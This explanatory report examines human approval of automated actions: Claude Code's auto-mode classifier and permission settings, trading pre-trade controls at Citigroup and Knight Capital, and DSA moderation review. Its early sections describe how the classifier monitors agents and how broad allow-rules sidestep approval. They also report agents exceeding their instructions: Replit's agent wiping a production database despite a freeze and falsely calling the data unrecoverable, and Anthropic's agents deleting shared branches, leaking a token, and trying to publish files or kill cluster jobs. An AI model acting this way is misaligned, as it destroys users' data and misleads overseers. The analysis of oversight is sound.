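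With this design, if the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. When Anthropic gave the classifier more information, it was worse at catching overeager actions. When Anthropic gave it only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

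The classifier needs the user's messages to judge whether she authorised the action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on her own machine, so the classifier should block the deletion. Under the current rules, approval in conversation has to be specific. Telling the agent that it can "force-push", which overwrites the shared history of the code, does not authorise a force-push unless the user also names the branch.

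Agents can also delegate work to other agents. The first agent's instruction looks like a message from the user to the second agent, so a check based on the user's wishes would treat every delegated task as authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the second agent starts. It reviews the work again at the end, but if it finds a problem then, it only issues a warning.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user cannot change either limit. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

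That return to a person works only if someone is there. In March, Anthropic wrote that a run with no screen for showing a prompt would end when it reached the limit. The rule in the current documentation is less strict, and the agent skips the blocked action and keeps working. A developer is on the loop while watching auto mode and out of the loop after leaving it to run unattended.

### How many people had already stopped checking

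When Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, it reported that users approved 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, up from 93% in its earlier article. It also reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, where users had almost nothing to approve.

The 97% approval rate does not prove that people approve commands without reading them, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all the commands if nearly all were harmless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they pay attention to some requests. But people may reject a plan because they want a different design, which has little to do with safety. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment in which paid testers caught far fewer planted dangerous commands than the classifier did.

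The figures on allow-rules are more worrying because they concern people who appear to have approval switched on. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules broad enough to have much the same effect. It does not make clear whether these are shares of all active users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or only of those with a rule, in which case about half did.

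A rule can look narrow and still have this effect. Suppose the wholesaler's developer gets tired of approving commands that run Python, a programming language, and writes a rule for them:

`Bash(python:*)`

Bash is a common shell, and the asterisk stands for whatever follows the word "python", which here is a program the agent writes. A Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or start other programs, so the rule allows almost everything the prompt was meant to catch. This matters even if the agent has no bad intentions, because it routinely writes Python. The bottom of the developer's screen still shows that Manual mode is on, and she still gets prompts for minor commands that the rule doesn't cover.

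Auto mode suspends broad rules that approve commands automatically, then restores them when the user leaves the mode. Otherwise, the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the classifier. A developer with a broad rule can therefore face a stricter check in auto mode than in Manual mode, although the names suggest the opposite. Anthropic concedes that its list of broad rules will always be incomplete.

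### Damage when nobody was asked

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a business community for software founders, described on X how Replit's coding agent had wiped his production database. Replit's customers create software by describing it, and Lemkin was using the agent to build an application. He had declared a freeze, and the project's instructions barred the agent from changing anything without explicit permission. The agent ran the destructive command anyway, then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored.

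Lemkin had asked for a human in the loop, but only as text given to the model. Replit had no setting to enforce the freeze, so the software ran the command without waiting for his answer. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones. He also promised a mode for planning without changing code. The separation is probably the better remedy, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, even if someone approves the command.

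Claude Code has a milder form of the same weakness. If a user tells the agent not to upload anything until she has reviewed it, the classifier treats her message as a reason to block uploads. But Claude Code does not store the message as a rule, so her instruction can disappear when the software condenses the earlier conversation in a long session. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a hard guarantee to write a deny rule instead.

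Anthropic keeps a log of its own agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared server, another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic does not say which permission mode was on in any of these cases, so they are not evidence that an approval prompt would have stopped the agents, and an engineer who approves 97% of requests might have approved these too.

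Anthropic has also described actions that auto mode stopped. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. Anthropic chose these examples for an article promoting the feature, but bypass mode has no classifier that could have stopped either action.

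### How the default changed

Anthropic took about six months to turn auto mode from an optional preview into the mode Claude Code normally starts in. It launched on 24 March 2026, only on the Team plan for businesses. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described the existing default, which required approval for every file write and shell command, as "purposefully conservative". Auto mode came to the individual Pro plan in late May, and by 10 July every Claude Code user could choose it.

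On 7 August Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode a week later. Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* on 14 August that the change had taken effect. Customers on the Enterprise plan, and those who use Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon, still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

That exception lasted until 28 September. From then on, according to Anthropic's change log, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the editor VS Code started in auto mode "on every plan and provider" unless somebody had configured another mode. Anthropic scheduled the next extension for the last week of October, when it would cover most of the Claude apps for customers on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

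Developers at enterprise customers now start in auto mode in Claude Code, unless their organisation has chosen otherwise or has applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, most new tasks on the Enterprise plan still start in "Manually approve" mode, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. The exception is the Chrome browser panel, where new tasks already start with automatic approval. An employee who asks Cowork for help with a spreadsheet may therefore have to approve more steps than a colleague who has Claude Code running shell commands.

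The new default did not override the settings of people who had already chosen a mode. Some of them were asked once whether they wanted to switch, and those who declined kept their setting. Everyone else got a notice the first time a session started in auto mode.

But an organisation can rely on a default without having chosen it. Suppose a manager at the wholesaler, which is on the Team plan, told a customer in July that its developer approves every command an agent runs. That was true because Claude Code required approval by default and the developer had never changed the settings. On 14 August it stopped being true, although nobody at the wholesaler had done anything. The developer would have seen the notice, but the manager and the customer would not.

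Whether the new default made people safer depends on what they did before. A developer who used to work in bypass mode gains a check. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. It also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes for review, which gives employers a reason to like the new default. The comparison doesn't show that auto mode caused the increase, since the most enthusiastic agent users may have been the first to adopt it.

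### What an administrator can fix for everyone

A company can take the choice away from its developers through managed settings, which override almost any setting in a developer's own files or in a project. An administrator who wants a person to approve each command needs several managed settings, because each blocks a different way of skipping approval.

| Managed setting | What it fixes | What a developer can still do |
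|---|---|---|
| `defaultMode` | The mode in which terminal sessions start | Switch to another available mode |
| `disableBypassPermissionsMode` | Nobody can use bypass mode | Use auto mode or accept-edits mode, and add allow-rules |
| `disableAutoMode` | Nobody can use auto mode | Use accept-edits mode, add allow-rules, and use bypass mode unless that is disabled too |
| `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` | Only the organisation's permission rules count | Switch to another available mode |

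The last setting is easy to overlook, but without it Claude Code combines the organisation's rules with the developer's. She cannot remove the organisation's rules, but she can add her own, including a broad rule that allows Python. Anthropic's documentation includes a sample policy that turns off bypass mode and ignores developers' own rules. The sample does not turn off auto mode, so the classifier would still make most of the decisions at a company that copied it.

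Even with all four settings in place, a developer could choose accept-edits mode and let the agent change files without asking. She could also approve every command without reading it.

Administrators can use the same power to remove approval. Garner Health, an American company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees through managed settings. Gusto, which sells payroll software, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether. In Cowork, two separate organisation settings control whether members may use automatic approval and whether new tasks start with it. Both are on unless an owner turns them off, though the second does not yet apply to most tasks on the Enterprise plan. Members can switch modes during a session.

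Other coding agents have similar controls. The data company Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* describes a policy file for its agent, Cortex Code, that only someone with administrator rights on the computer can change. Cortex Code displays a banner at startup when such a policy is in force, so the developer knows about it. Codex's equivalent is a file called `requirements.toml`, according to the security company PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*, a tool for writing such policies.

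How easily users can bypass a policy depends on where the company stores it. Anthropic considers settings stored on the device the stronger option because the operating system can stop users from editing them. That protection is weaker for developers who have administrator rights on their own laptops, as many do. Windows can also store a policy in a location that any user can edit, and Anthropic advises treating a policy stored there as a convenience, not enforcement.

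An organisation can instead deliver the policy from Anthropic's servers. By default, if Claude Code cannot fetch the policy when it starts, it uses the last copy it received. If the machine has never received one, Claude Code runs without the server's policy, although Anthropic can require an organisation's settings to load first. An administrator can instead block Claude Code from starting when the fetch fails, but then developers could not use it at all if the connection were interrupted.

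Companies that use both methods can also disable their own policy by accident. Claude Code normally takes its policy from the highest-ranked source that contains any setting and ignores most of the settings in the others. Suppose the wholesaler turns off bypass mode in a file on the developer's laptop, and months later someone uses the server to set how long Claude Code keeps old sessions. The server ranks higher, so bypass mode becomes available again. Claude Code gives no warning that it skipped the file, but the developer can find out by running a status command. An administrator can prevent this by setting Claude Code to combine the sources.

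The people who control these settings can remove any of them. On the Team and Enterprise plans, anyone with the Owner role can edit the server's policy from a web page. If an Owner deletes the line that disables auto mode, developers' copies of Claude Code receive the change the next time they start, or within about an hour if they are already running.

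## What happened when trading controls could be clicked through?

Share trading had fast software and warnings that people could dismiss long before coding agents did. When a trader at a large bank places an order, software usually splits it into smaller orders and chooses when, at what price or in what quantity to send each one to an exchange. Regulators call this algorithmic trading. Before an order reaches the exchange, it has to pass pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks against limits the firm has set.

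Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares at €20 each but types 1,000,000 shares at €2. A price limit would catch the €2, which is far from the latest market price. A size limit would catch the million shares. A value limit applies to the price times the number of shares, so a limit of €1 million per order would catch the €2 million total.

A hard block cancels any order that exceeds the limit, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block displays a warning that the trader can click past. Firms often use both, with the soft block set at a lower level. A soft block is an approval gate, but traders are checking orders they have just typed themselves, whereas the wholesaler's clerk checks what an agent has proposed.

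### Fourteen minutes at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's main London subsidiary meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. Two British regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct the morning almost minute by minute.

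It was a public holiday in Britain, but many European exchanges were open. A client had asked to sell futures on a worldwide share index, and the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares to offset part of the bank's risk. One of the tools for building baskets was unavailable, so at 8:54 the trader entered the basket directly in PTE, the desk's order-entry system.

PTE accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each of which was worth more than $7,600. The trader then checked the size of the basket in a field that normally showed its value. The data feed for that field was down, so PTE used a price of minus one and displayed minus 58 million. The trader saw the expected digits and clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

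At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, 65 of them hard blocks and the rest soft. Only 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and PTE did not require the trader to scroll. The order had also triggered a soft block on the basket's total value, but PTE could not calculate that total without market data. The only explanation in that warning, at the bottom of the list, was that the value "cannot be found". The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override.

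The hard blocks cancelled some of the orders. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", which showed the value of the rest as about $196 billion, roughly 3,400 times what the trader had intended to sell.

The orders went to CitiSmart, the bank's algorithmic trading system, which began selling in small pieces to spread the sales over the day. Within six seconds it had issued 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave and had handed over at 8:48 to a desk that mainly monitored outside clients' orders. Nobody there escalated the alerts. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and the desk called colleagues and checked newswires to find out why.

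At 9:07 the trader opened a different program to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The trader expected to see the bank holding a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. Instead the program showed a quickly growing $800 million position in the opposite direction. The trader went back to PTE, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30.

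Another team, responsible for spotting disorderly markets, emailed the covering desk at 9:31. Its software had filtered out all but eight of the relevant alerts. When nobody replied, the team followed up four hours later.

| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks in PTE cancelled part of it | 58 | $248bn |
| CitiSmart rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
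| The algorithm received the rest | 284 | $189bn |
| Other controls suspended orders during the selling | 242 | $163bn |
| The algorithm sold shares before the trader cancelled | 283, in part | $1.4bn |

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, each after a 30% discount for settling. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA.

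### Why the clicks did not help

The trader was involved throughout the order entry and approved the basket three times in about two minutes. The first approval relied on a false number, and the second on a list the trader had not read. But the last pop-up was short and showed the correct total, and the trader still approved the basket, so better information alone might not have prevented the mistake.

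In November 2020, another order from the same desk went wrong after a trader closed the same kind of pop-up. That trader told the bank that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Warning fatigue is also a likely explanation for what the trader in 2022 did, though neither notice establishes what that trader was thinking. The FCA (2024) blamed "poor design" for letting that trader override the alert without reading all of it.

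Citigroup had reason to know that its soft blocks were weak. In August 2020, its internal auditors reported that nobody in its European business was monitoring whether traders' overrides in PTE were appropriate. The bank therefore had no good way to tell which soft blocks made traders think and which ones they dismissed every day.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, and in 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The London desk had only a soft block on the total, at $100 million. It also had a hard block, which a trader could not override, of $2 billion on the order for each stock. That limit was far too high to stop a typing error, because a basket of 349 stocks could reach $698 billion without exceeding it.

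CitiSmart also suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, as the pandemic made markets volatile, the bank raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. The FCA found that the 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold.

Most of the remedies were changes to settings. Within eleven days the bank had added a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London, cut the limit for each stock to $250 million and restored the 5% threshold.

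In another part of the bank, traders could change the limits themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes, 31 of them increases, to the maximum value in a system that quoted prices to clients. An internal committee was supposed to approve such changes, but the traders did not know this, and the software let them make the changes without approval.

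Citigroup also turned off a control by accident. In January 2021 its technology team disabled some checks in the program that sent orders to exchanges, because CitiSmart already performed them. A software bug disabled the check for duplicate orders too. That May, one client's order turned into more than a million orders, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed before the bank did, because the disabled check would have sent the alert to the bank's monitoring staff.

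### How an old flag cost Knight Capital $460 million

The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after it reused an old software setting for a new purpose. Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, set out the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

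Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

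In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. To activate the code, Knight reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker) that had formerly activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to do so.

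When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, a flag set to "yes" started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The flag had the same correct value on all these orders, so an inspector would also have had to know which code read it to know what it did.

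Knight's staff had several chances to intervene. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior employees noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. That limit was not connected to any control that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

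The technology team then tried to fix the router while it was still trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers started running Power Peg as well. Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check on the orders leaving the router, such as comparing them with the orders that had entered it, and no company-wide limit that would stop trading automatically. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's loss, so the loss itself was probably the stronger warning to other brokers.

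### Who controls the limits under American law

The SEC adopted the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges and similar trading venues, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. These brokers must have controls reasonably designed to stop erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

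The rule gives the broker direct and exclusive authority over these controls, with a narrow exception that lets it assign some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a broker. A hedge fund that trades through a broker's connection therefore cannot raise the broker's limits or switch them off. This is better than a setting that the person it restrains can change. But when a broker trades with its own money, the firm that wants the order to go through also controls the limit.

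The annual certificate's reliability depends on the review behind it. Knight's chief executive signed one in March 2012, five months before the failure. It mistakenly certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The chief executive did not notice the difference and believed the controls complied. The underlying reviews had not covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

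### How a European firm can release a blocked order

The European Union's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send to an exchange. They must also count how often an algorithm repeats a strategy. After a preset number of repetitions, the system shuts down until a designated employee turns it back on. A control like this might have stopped Power Peg within seconds. Britain kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU.

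A firm may still want to send an order that its controls have blocked, perhaps because a client really does want to sell an unusually large holding. Article 15(6) sets conditions for doing so:

- The exception must concern a specific trade.
- It must be temporary, and the circumstances must be exceptional.
- The firm's risk management staff must verify it.
- An individual whom the firm has designated must authorise it.

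The Article 15(6) procedure is much stricter than a button marked "Override soft warnings", because the trader cannot release the order alone and the exception does not change the limit for later orders. It is close to an emergency override, but the article does not explicitly require a review afterwards. The article also does not require the firm to tell its regulator, and it lets the firm choose whom to designate.

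The procedure matters mostly for hard blocks. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, distinguished hard blocks from soft ones in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Firms must have hard blocks, and traders may not override them without a thorough review of the limits, even with someone else's consent. Firms may also have soft blocks, which traders may override. On that reading, Citigroup would have needed special authorisation to release the 58 orders that its hard blocks stopped, but not the 291 that had triggered only soft blocks.

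ESMA recommends making soft blocks harder to dismiss, for example by requiring the trader to re-enter the order's details. That might have helped at Citigroup, because retyping the value would have given the trader another chance to notice the wrong field. ESMA also wants monitoring staff to see soft-block warnings, and expects firms to apply limits to the whole order as well as to the pieces it is split into. The briefing is not binding. It followed a review that regulators began after the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which happened during the Citigroup sale.

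Trading venues set their own limits, which a trading firm cannot change. Under the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, a venue must reject an order that exceeds its limit, but can make a temporary exception if the firm asks. This limit is harder to override than a firm's own because the venue has to agree. However, a firm can often avoid it by splitting the order into smaller ones.

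In May 2018, an exchange rejected a Citigroup client's order for exceeding the exchange's €20 million limit. Citigroup's desk split the order in two, which is normal practice for large orders, and resubmitted it. The desk was supposed to buy and sell the same number of shares, but only one of the purchases reached the closing auction, without its matching sale. The price jumped, and the bank lost $2.7 million. In its briefing, ESMA tells firms to prevent traders from splitting an order to get round the firm's own hard blocks, much as the wholesaler's agent could split an invoice.

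### The kill function

European firms must also have a kill function, which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. This puts a person on the loop, but it cannot reverse completed trades. If Citigroup had cancelled all its open orders at 8:58, it would have avoided most of the sales, but somebody would first have needed to realise that the bank was causing the fall in prices.

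The regulation requires both traders and independent risk staff to monitor algorithmic trading as it happens, with alerts appearing within five seconds of the event. Its *General Organisational Requirements* give compliance staff either direct access to the kill function or constant contact with someone who has it. Citigroup's experience shows why fast alerts are not enough. CitiSmart raised its alerts almost immediately, but the trader did not stop the sale until more than thirteen minutes later, after looking at an unrelated screen.

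### Trading agents and human approval

Regulators' recent statements on AI agents that trade do not require a person to approve each order. In the United States, much of this guidance comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) includes a new section on generative AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) understood FINRA to expect "at least some level of human oversight and/or modified quality control testing". If that reading is right, a firm could rely on testing instead of human oversight.

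In January 2026, FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* described agents that analyse markets, devise strategies and carry out trades "with varying levels of human oversight". FINRA asked firms for feedback on how they were using agents. According to Mondaq's *FINRA highlights supervisory risks and use cases for agentic AI*, FINRA has also warned that agents may act without meaningful human validation unless firms define and enforce approval mechanisms. But FINRA's *Types of AI Agents* (2026) creates no new requirements and notes that existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. An agent's orders must therefore pass the same limits as a trader's.

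ESMA gives human approval even less weight. If a computer has chosen an order's price, timing or quantity, ESMA treats the trading as algorithmic and the firm needs all the required controls, even if a trader authorises every order before it is sent. This is sensible, since otherwise a firm could replace its hard blocks with an employee who clicks to approve each order.

ESMA recognises that AI changes the risk. It notes in its briefing that some firms use generative AI and other advanced methods to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often with no human intervention. Firms should take this into account when they design their limits. The EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, so its human oversight requirements for high-risk systems do not apply.

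The rules therefore rely mainly on automatic limits, while people set the limits, watch for trouble and authorise exceptions. At Citigroup, automatic controls stopped far more than the trader did. But the rules let each firm decide how high to set its limits. A regulator can object, but it may not know about a particular gap, and even repeated criticism can be slow to work. The PRA criticised Citigroup's controls every year from 2018 to 2021, and in 2020 it wrote to firms about the importance of hard and soft blocks on large trades. In May 2022, the London desk still had no hard block on the total value of a basket.

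AI agents could make soft blocks even weaker. Retyping an order, as ESMA suggests, slows a person down and may expose a mistake, but an agent could instantly fill in the same fields with the same wrong number. ESMA's briefing does not address whether an agent may override a soft block, so a firm that wants a person to make that decision has to build the restriction itself.

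## Does the law keep a person in content moderation decisions?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, lets a platform such as Facebook or TikTok remove a post before any person has looked at it. A person has to become involved only if somebody complains, and lawyers disagree about what that person must do. The rule applies to content moderation, which means finding posts that break the law or a platform's own rules and then deleting them, hiding them or limiting their audience.

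### How a post reaches a person

Suppose the furniture wholesaler advertises an antique gun cabinet on a platform that bans the sale of firearms. The platform's classifier scores every post from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break a rule, and it gives this one 0.82. Software removes any post that scores 0.95 or more and sends any post from 0.50 up to 0.95 to a queue for human reviewers. Posts below 0.50 stay up unless a user reports them. The wholesaler's post goes into the queue, where a reviewer sees that it advertises furniture and leaves it up.

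On a typical day, 100,000 posts score 0.50 or more, and 30,000 of them go to reviewers. The platform can cut the 30,000 to 3,000 by changing either threshold.

| Thresholds | Software removes | A person reviews | Stays up unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove from 0.95, queue from 0.50 | 70,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Remove from 0.55, queue from 0.50 | 97,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Remove from 0.95, queue from 0.90 | 70,000 | 3,000 | 27,000 |

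Either change reduces the share of these posts that a person sees from 30% to 3%. If the platform lowers the removal threshold, the software removes the gun cabinet post. If the platform raises the queue threshold, that post stays up, but some posts for real guns may stay up too. The platform's written policy might promise that trained reviewers assess posts when the software is unsure. The platform wouldn't need to change that policy, because the thresholds determine what counts as unsure.

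YouTube describes a similar process on its help pages. Its software may act alone when it has "a high degree of confidence" that a video breaks the rules, and otherwise sends the video to a reviewer. The help page does not give the threshold for high confidence. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also ranks the posts waiting for review. According to *Platforms on the hook* (Vargas Penagos, 2025), the ranking takes account of how serious and how likely a violation is, and how widely the post may spread.

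A few posts go through several rounds of human review. In May 2023 a Pakistani news outlet shared a video on Facebook of a politician telling parliament that public officials, including himself, should be hanged. Meta's software flagged the video 45 times. Two reviewers disagreed about whether it broke Meta's rules, and policy specialists then decided to leave it up. Meta referred the case to its Oversight Board, a partly independent body that reviews a small number of its decisions, and the board agreed with the specialists.

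Most posts do not get this treatment. If software removes the wholesaler's photograph of the gun cabinet, a person may not see it until the wholesaler appeals, and without an appeal the removal stands.

### Two readings of Article 20(6)

The DSA requires all but the smaller platforms to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Users can challenge the removal of a post, a limit on its visibility, the loss of income from it or the suspension of an account. Someone who reported a post can also challenge a decision to leave it up. Article 20(6), in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires platforms to decide complaints under the "supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not "solely on the basis of ...".

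This could mean that a person must consider every complaint. Article 20(6) applies to "decisions", and if software rejects the wholesaler's appeal by itself, that decision rests solely on automated means, however closely staff supervise the software. The article also lists supervision as a separate requirement, which suggests that supervision alone is not enough. In *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised*, Enarsson (2025) takes roughly this view, reading the DSA as requiring human review once a user contests a decision.

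Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue instead that staff only have to supervise the complaints system as a whole. Their Verfassungsblog article, *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), relies partly on the word "supervision" and partly on recital 58 in the law's explanatory preamble. Under that recital, complaint-handling systems should be "subject to human review where automated means are used". Grammatically, this requires human review of the systems, not of each complaint.

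The EU's copyright directive gives their argument some support. Vargas Penagos points out that under the directive, decisions to block or remove uploads "shall be subject to human review". EU legislators had therefore used plainer wording before they wrote the DSA.

Griffin and Stallman also make a practical argument, which is stronger than the grammatical one. Moderators already work quickly, for low pay and under demanding quotas, and a heavier workload would make them more likely to confirm whatever the software decided. Griffin and Stallman would rather have a smaller, better-paid group of experts examine representative samples of decisions and correct the software's recurring mistakes. But Griffin and Stallman think people who lose their accounts should generally be able to appeal to a human.

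The wording of Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) seems to favour involving a person in every complaint, and the article is binding, whereas recitals only help to interpret it. But Enarsson noted in 2025 that the EU's Court of Justice had not yet given clear guidance on the DSA, and Vargas Penagos considers Article 20(6) broad enough to allow many different arrangements.

The difference would matter a good deal in practice. Suppose the platform receives 40,000 complaints a week, lets software decide them, and has qualified staff examine a random 500. If the law only requires staff to supervise the system, this may be lawful, and the wholesaler's appeal has a one-in-eighty chance of reaching a person. The platform could also shrink the sample at any time. If the law requires a person for every complaint, the platform is breaking it, but might try to comply by paying people to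 click "confirm" 40,000 times a week.

European data protection law offers an argument against that shortcut. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone. According to Vargas Penagos, the official interpretations of that phrase seem intended to cover decisions where the human reviewer has no real authority to overturn the software. A court could read the similar phrase in Article 20(6) the same way.

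All of this applies only after a complaint. Vargas Penagos argues that data protection law does not require a person to review every moderation decision, because the DSA permits automated moderation and provides safeguards for it. The EU AI Act's oversight duties do not cover content moderation. A separate regulation calls for "human oversight and verification" when platforms use automated tools to find terrorist content, but most posts fall outside its scope.

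### What platforms have to disclose

When a platform restricts a post, it must tell the user why, and whether software found the post or helped make the decision. This duty does not cover "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is roughly spam. If software wrongly classifies a shop's advertisement as spam, the shop might therefore never learn that it could complain.

Platforms must also publish regular reports on their moderation, including the error rates of their automated systems and the training they give moderators. They send their decisions to restrict posts, with the reasons, to a public database that the European Commission maintains. Enarsson quotes TikTok's entry for a post it removed as hate speech. TikTok first describes its enforcement in general as "a mix of technology and human moderation", then reports that automated measures both detected this violation and made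 the decision.

Entries like this can reveal a change of threshold. If reviewers on the invented platform remove 60% of the posts they see, software accounts for about 80% of removals under the original settings and 98% after the platform lowers the removal threshold. Anyone following the database would notice the change if the platform labelled its decisions honestly. The database would also show fewer removals by people if the platform raised the queue threshold, but it could show the same thing if users posted fewer forbidden things. The 27,000 posts that stayed up without review would have no entries, because the database covers only restrictions.

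None of these disclosures show how carefully a person looked. A reviewer who glances at the gun cabinet for two seconds and agrees with the software has still taken part in the decision, and the platform can truthfully report that a person was involved. A low rate of successful appeals could mean either that the removals were accurate or that the people handling appeals upheld them by habit. Vargas Penagos could not even tell from Meta's first DSA reports whether people or software handled the appeals. YouTube promises that a human will review each appeal, but users cannot check this.

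Meta's recent accuracy figures have a similar limitation, because they combine the decisions of people and software and so do not show which made the mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one in ten was a mistake. Meta also put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything users posted. Because users posted hundreds of billions of items in the quarter, that limit would still allow some 200 million wrongful removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) added that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

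### When YouTube's reviewers stayed at home

The early months of the COVID-19 pandemic provide better evidence of what reviewers contribute. YouTube's software normally flagged possible violations for human reviewers, who found that millions of the flagged videos each quarter broke no rules. In spring 2020, YouTube kept many reviewers at home for their safety. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could either remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, or let software remove more videos without human review. These are essentially the two options in the gun cabinet example.

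YouTube chose to remove more videos, knowing that some of them did not break its rules. It accepted the lowest accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. The removal counts below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* and the appeal counts from MyJoyOnline, both reporting YouTube's data. The reinstatement rates come directly from YouTube.

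| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos YouTube removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos YouTube reinstated | about 41,000 | about 163,000 |

(YouTube described the rise in removals as "more than double", but these counts make it 87%.)

The success rate of appeals doubled, which is good evidence that YouTube was making more mistakes. It also suggests that the people handling appeals were paying attention, since reviewers who approved removals by habit would not have reversed half of the removals they reviewed.

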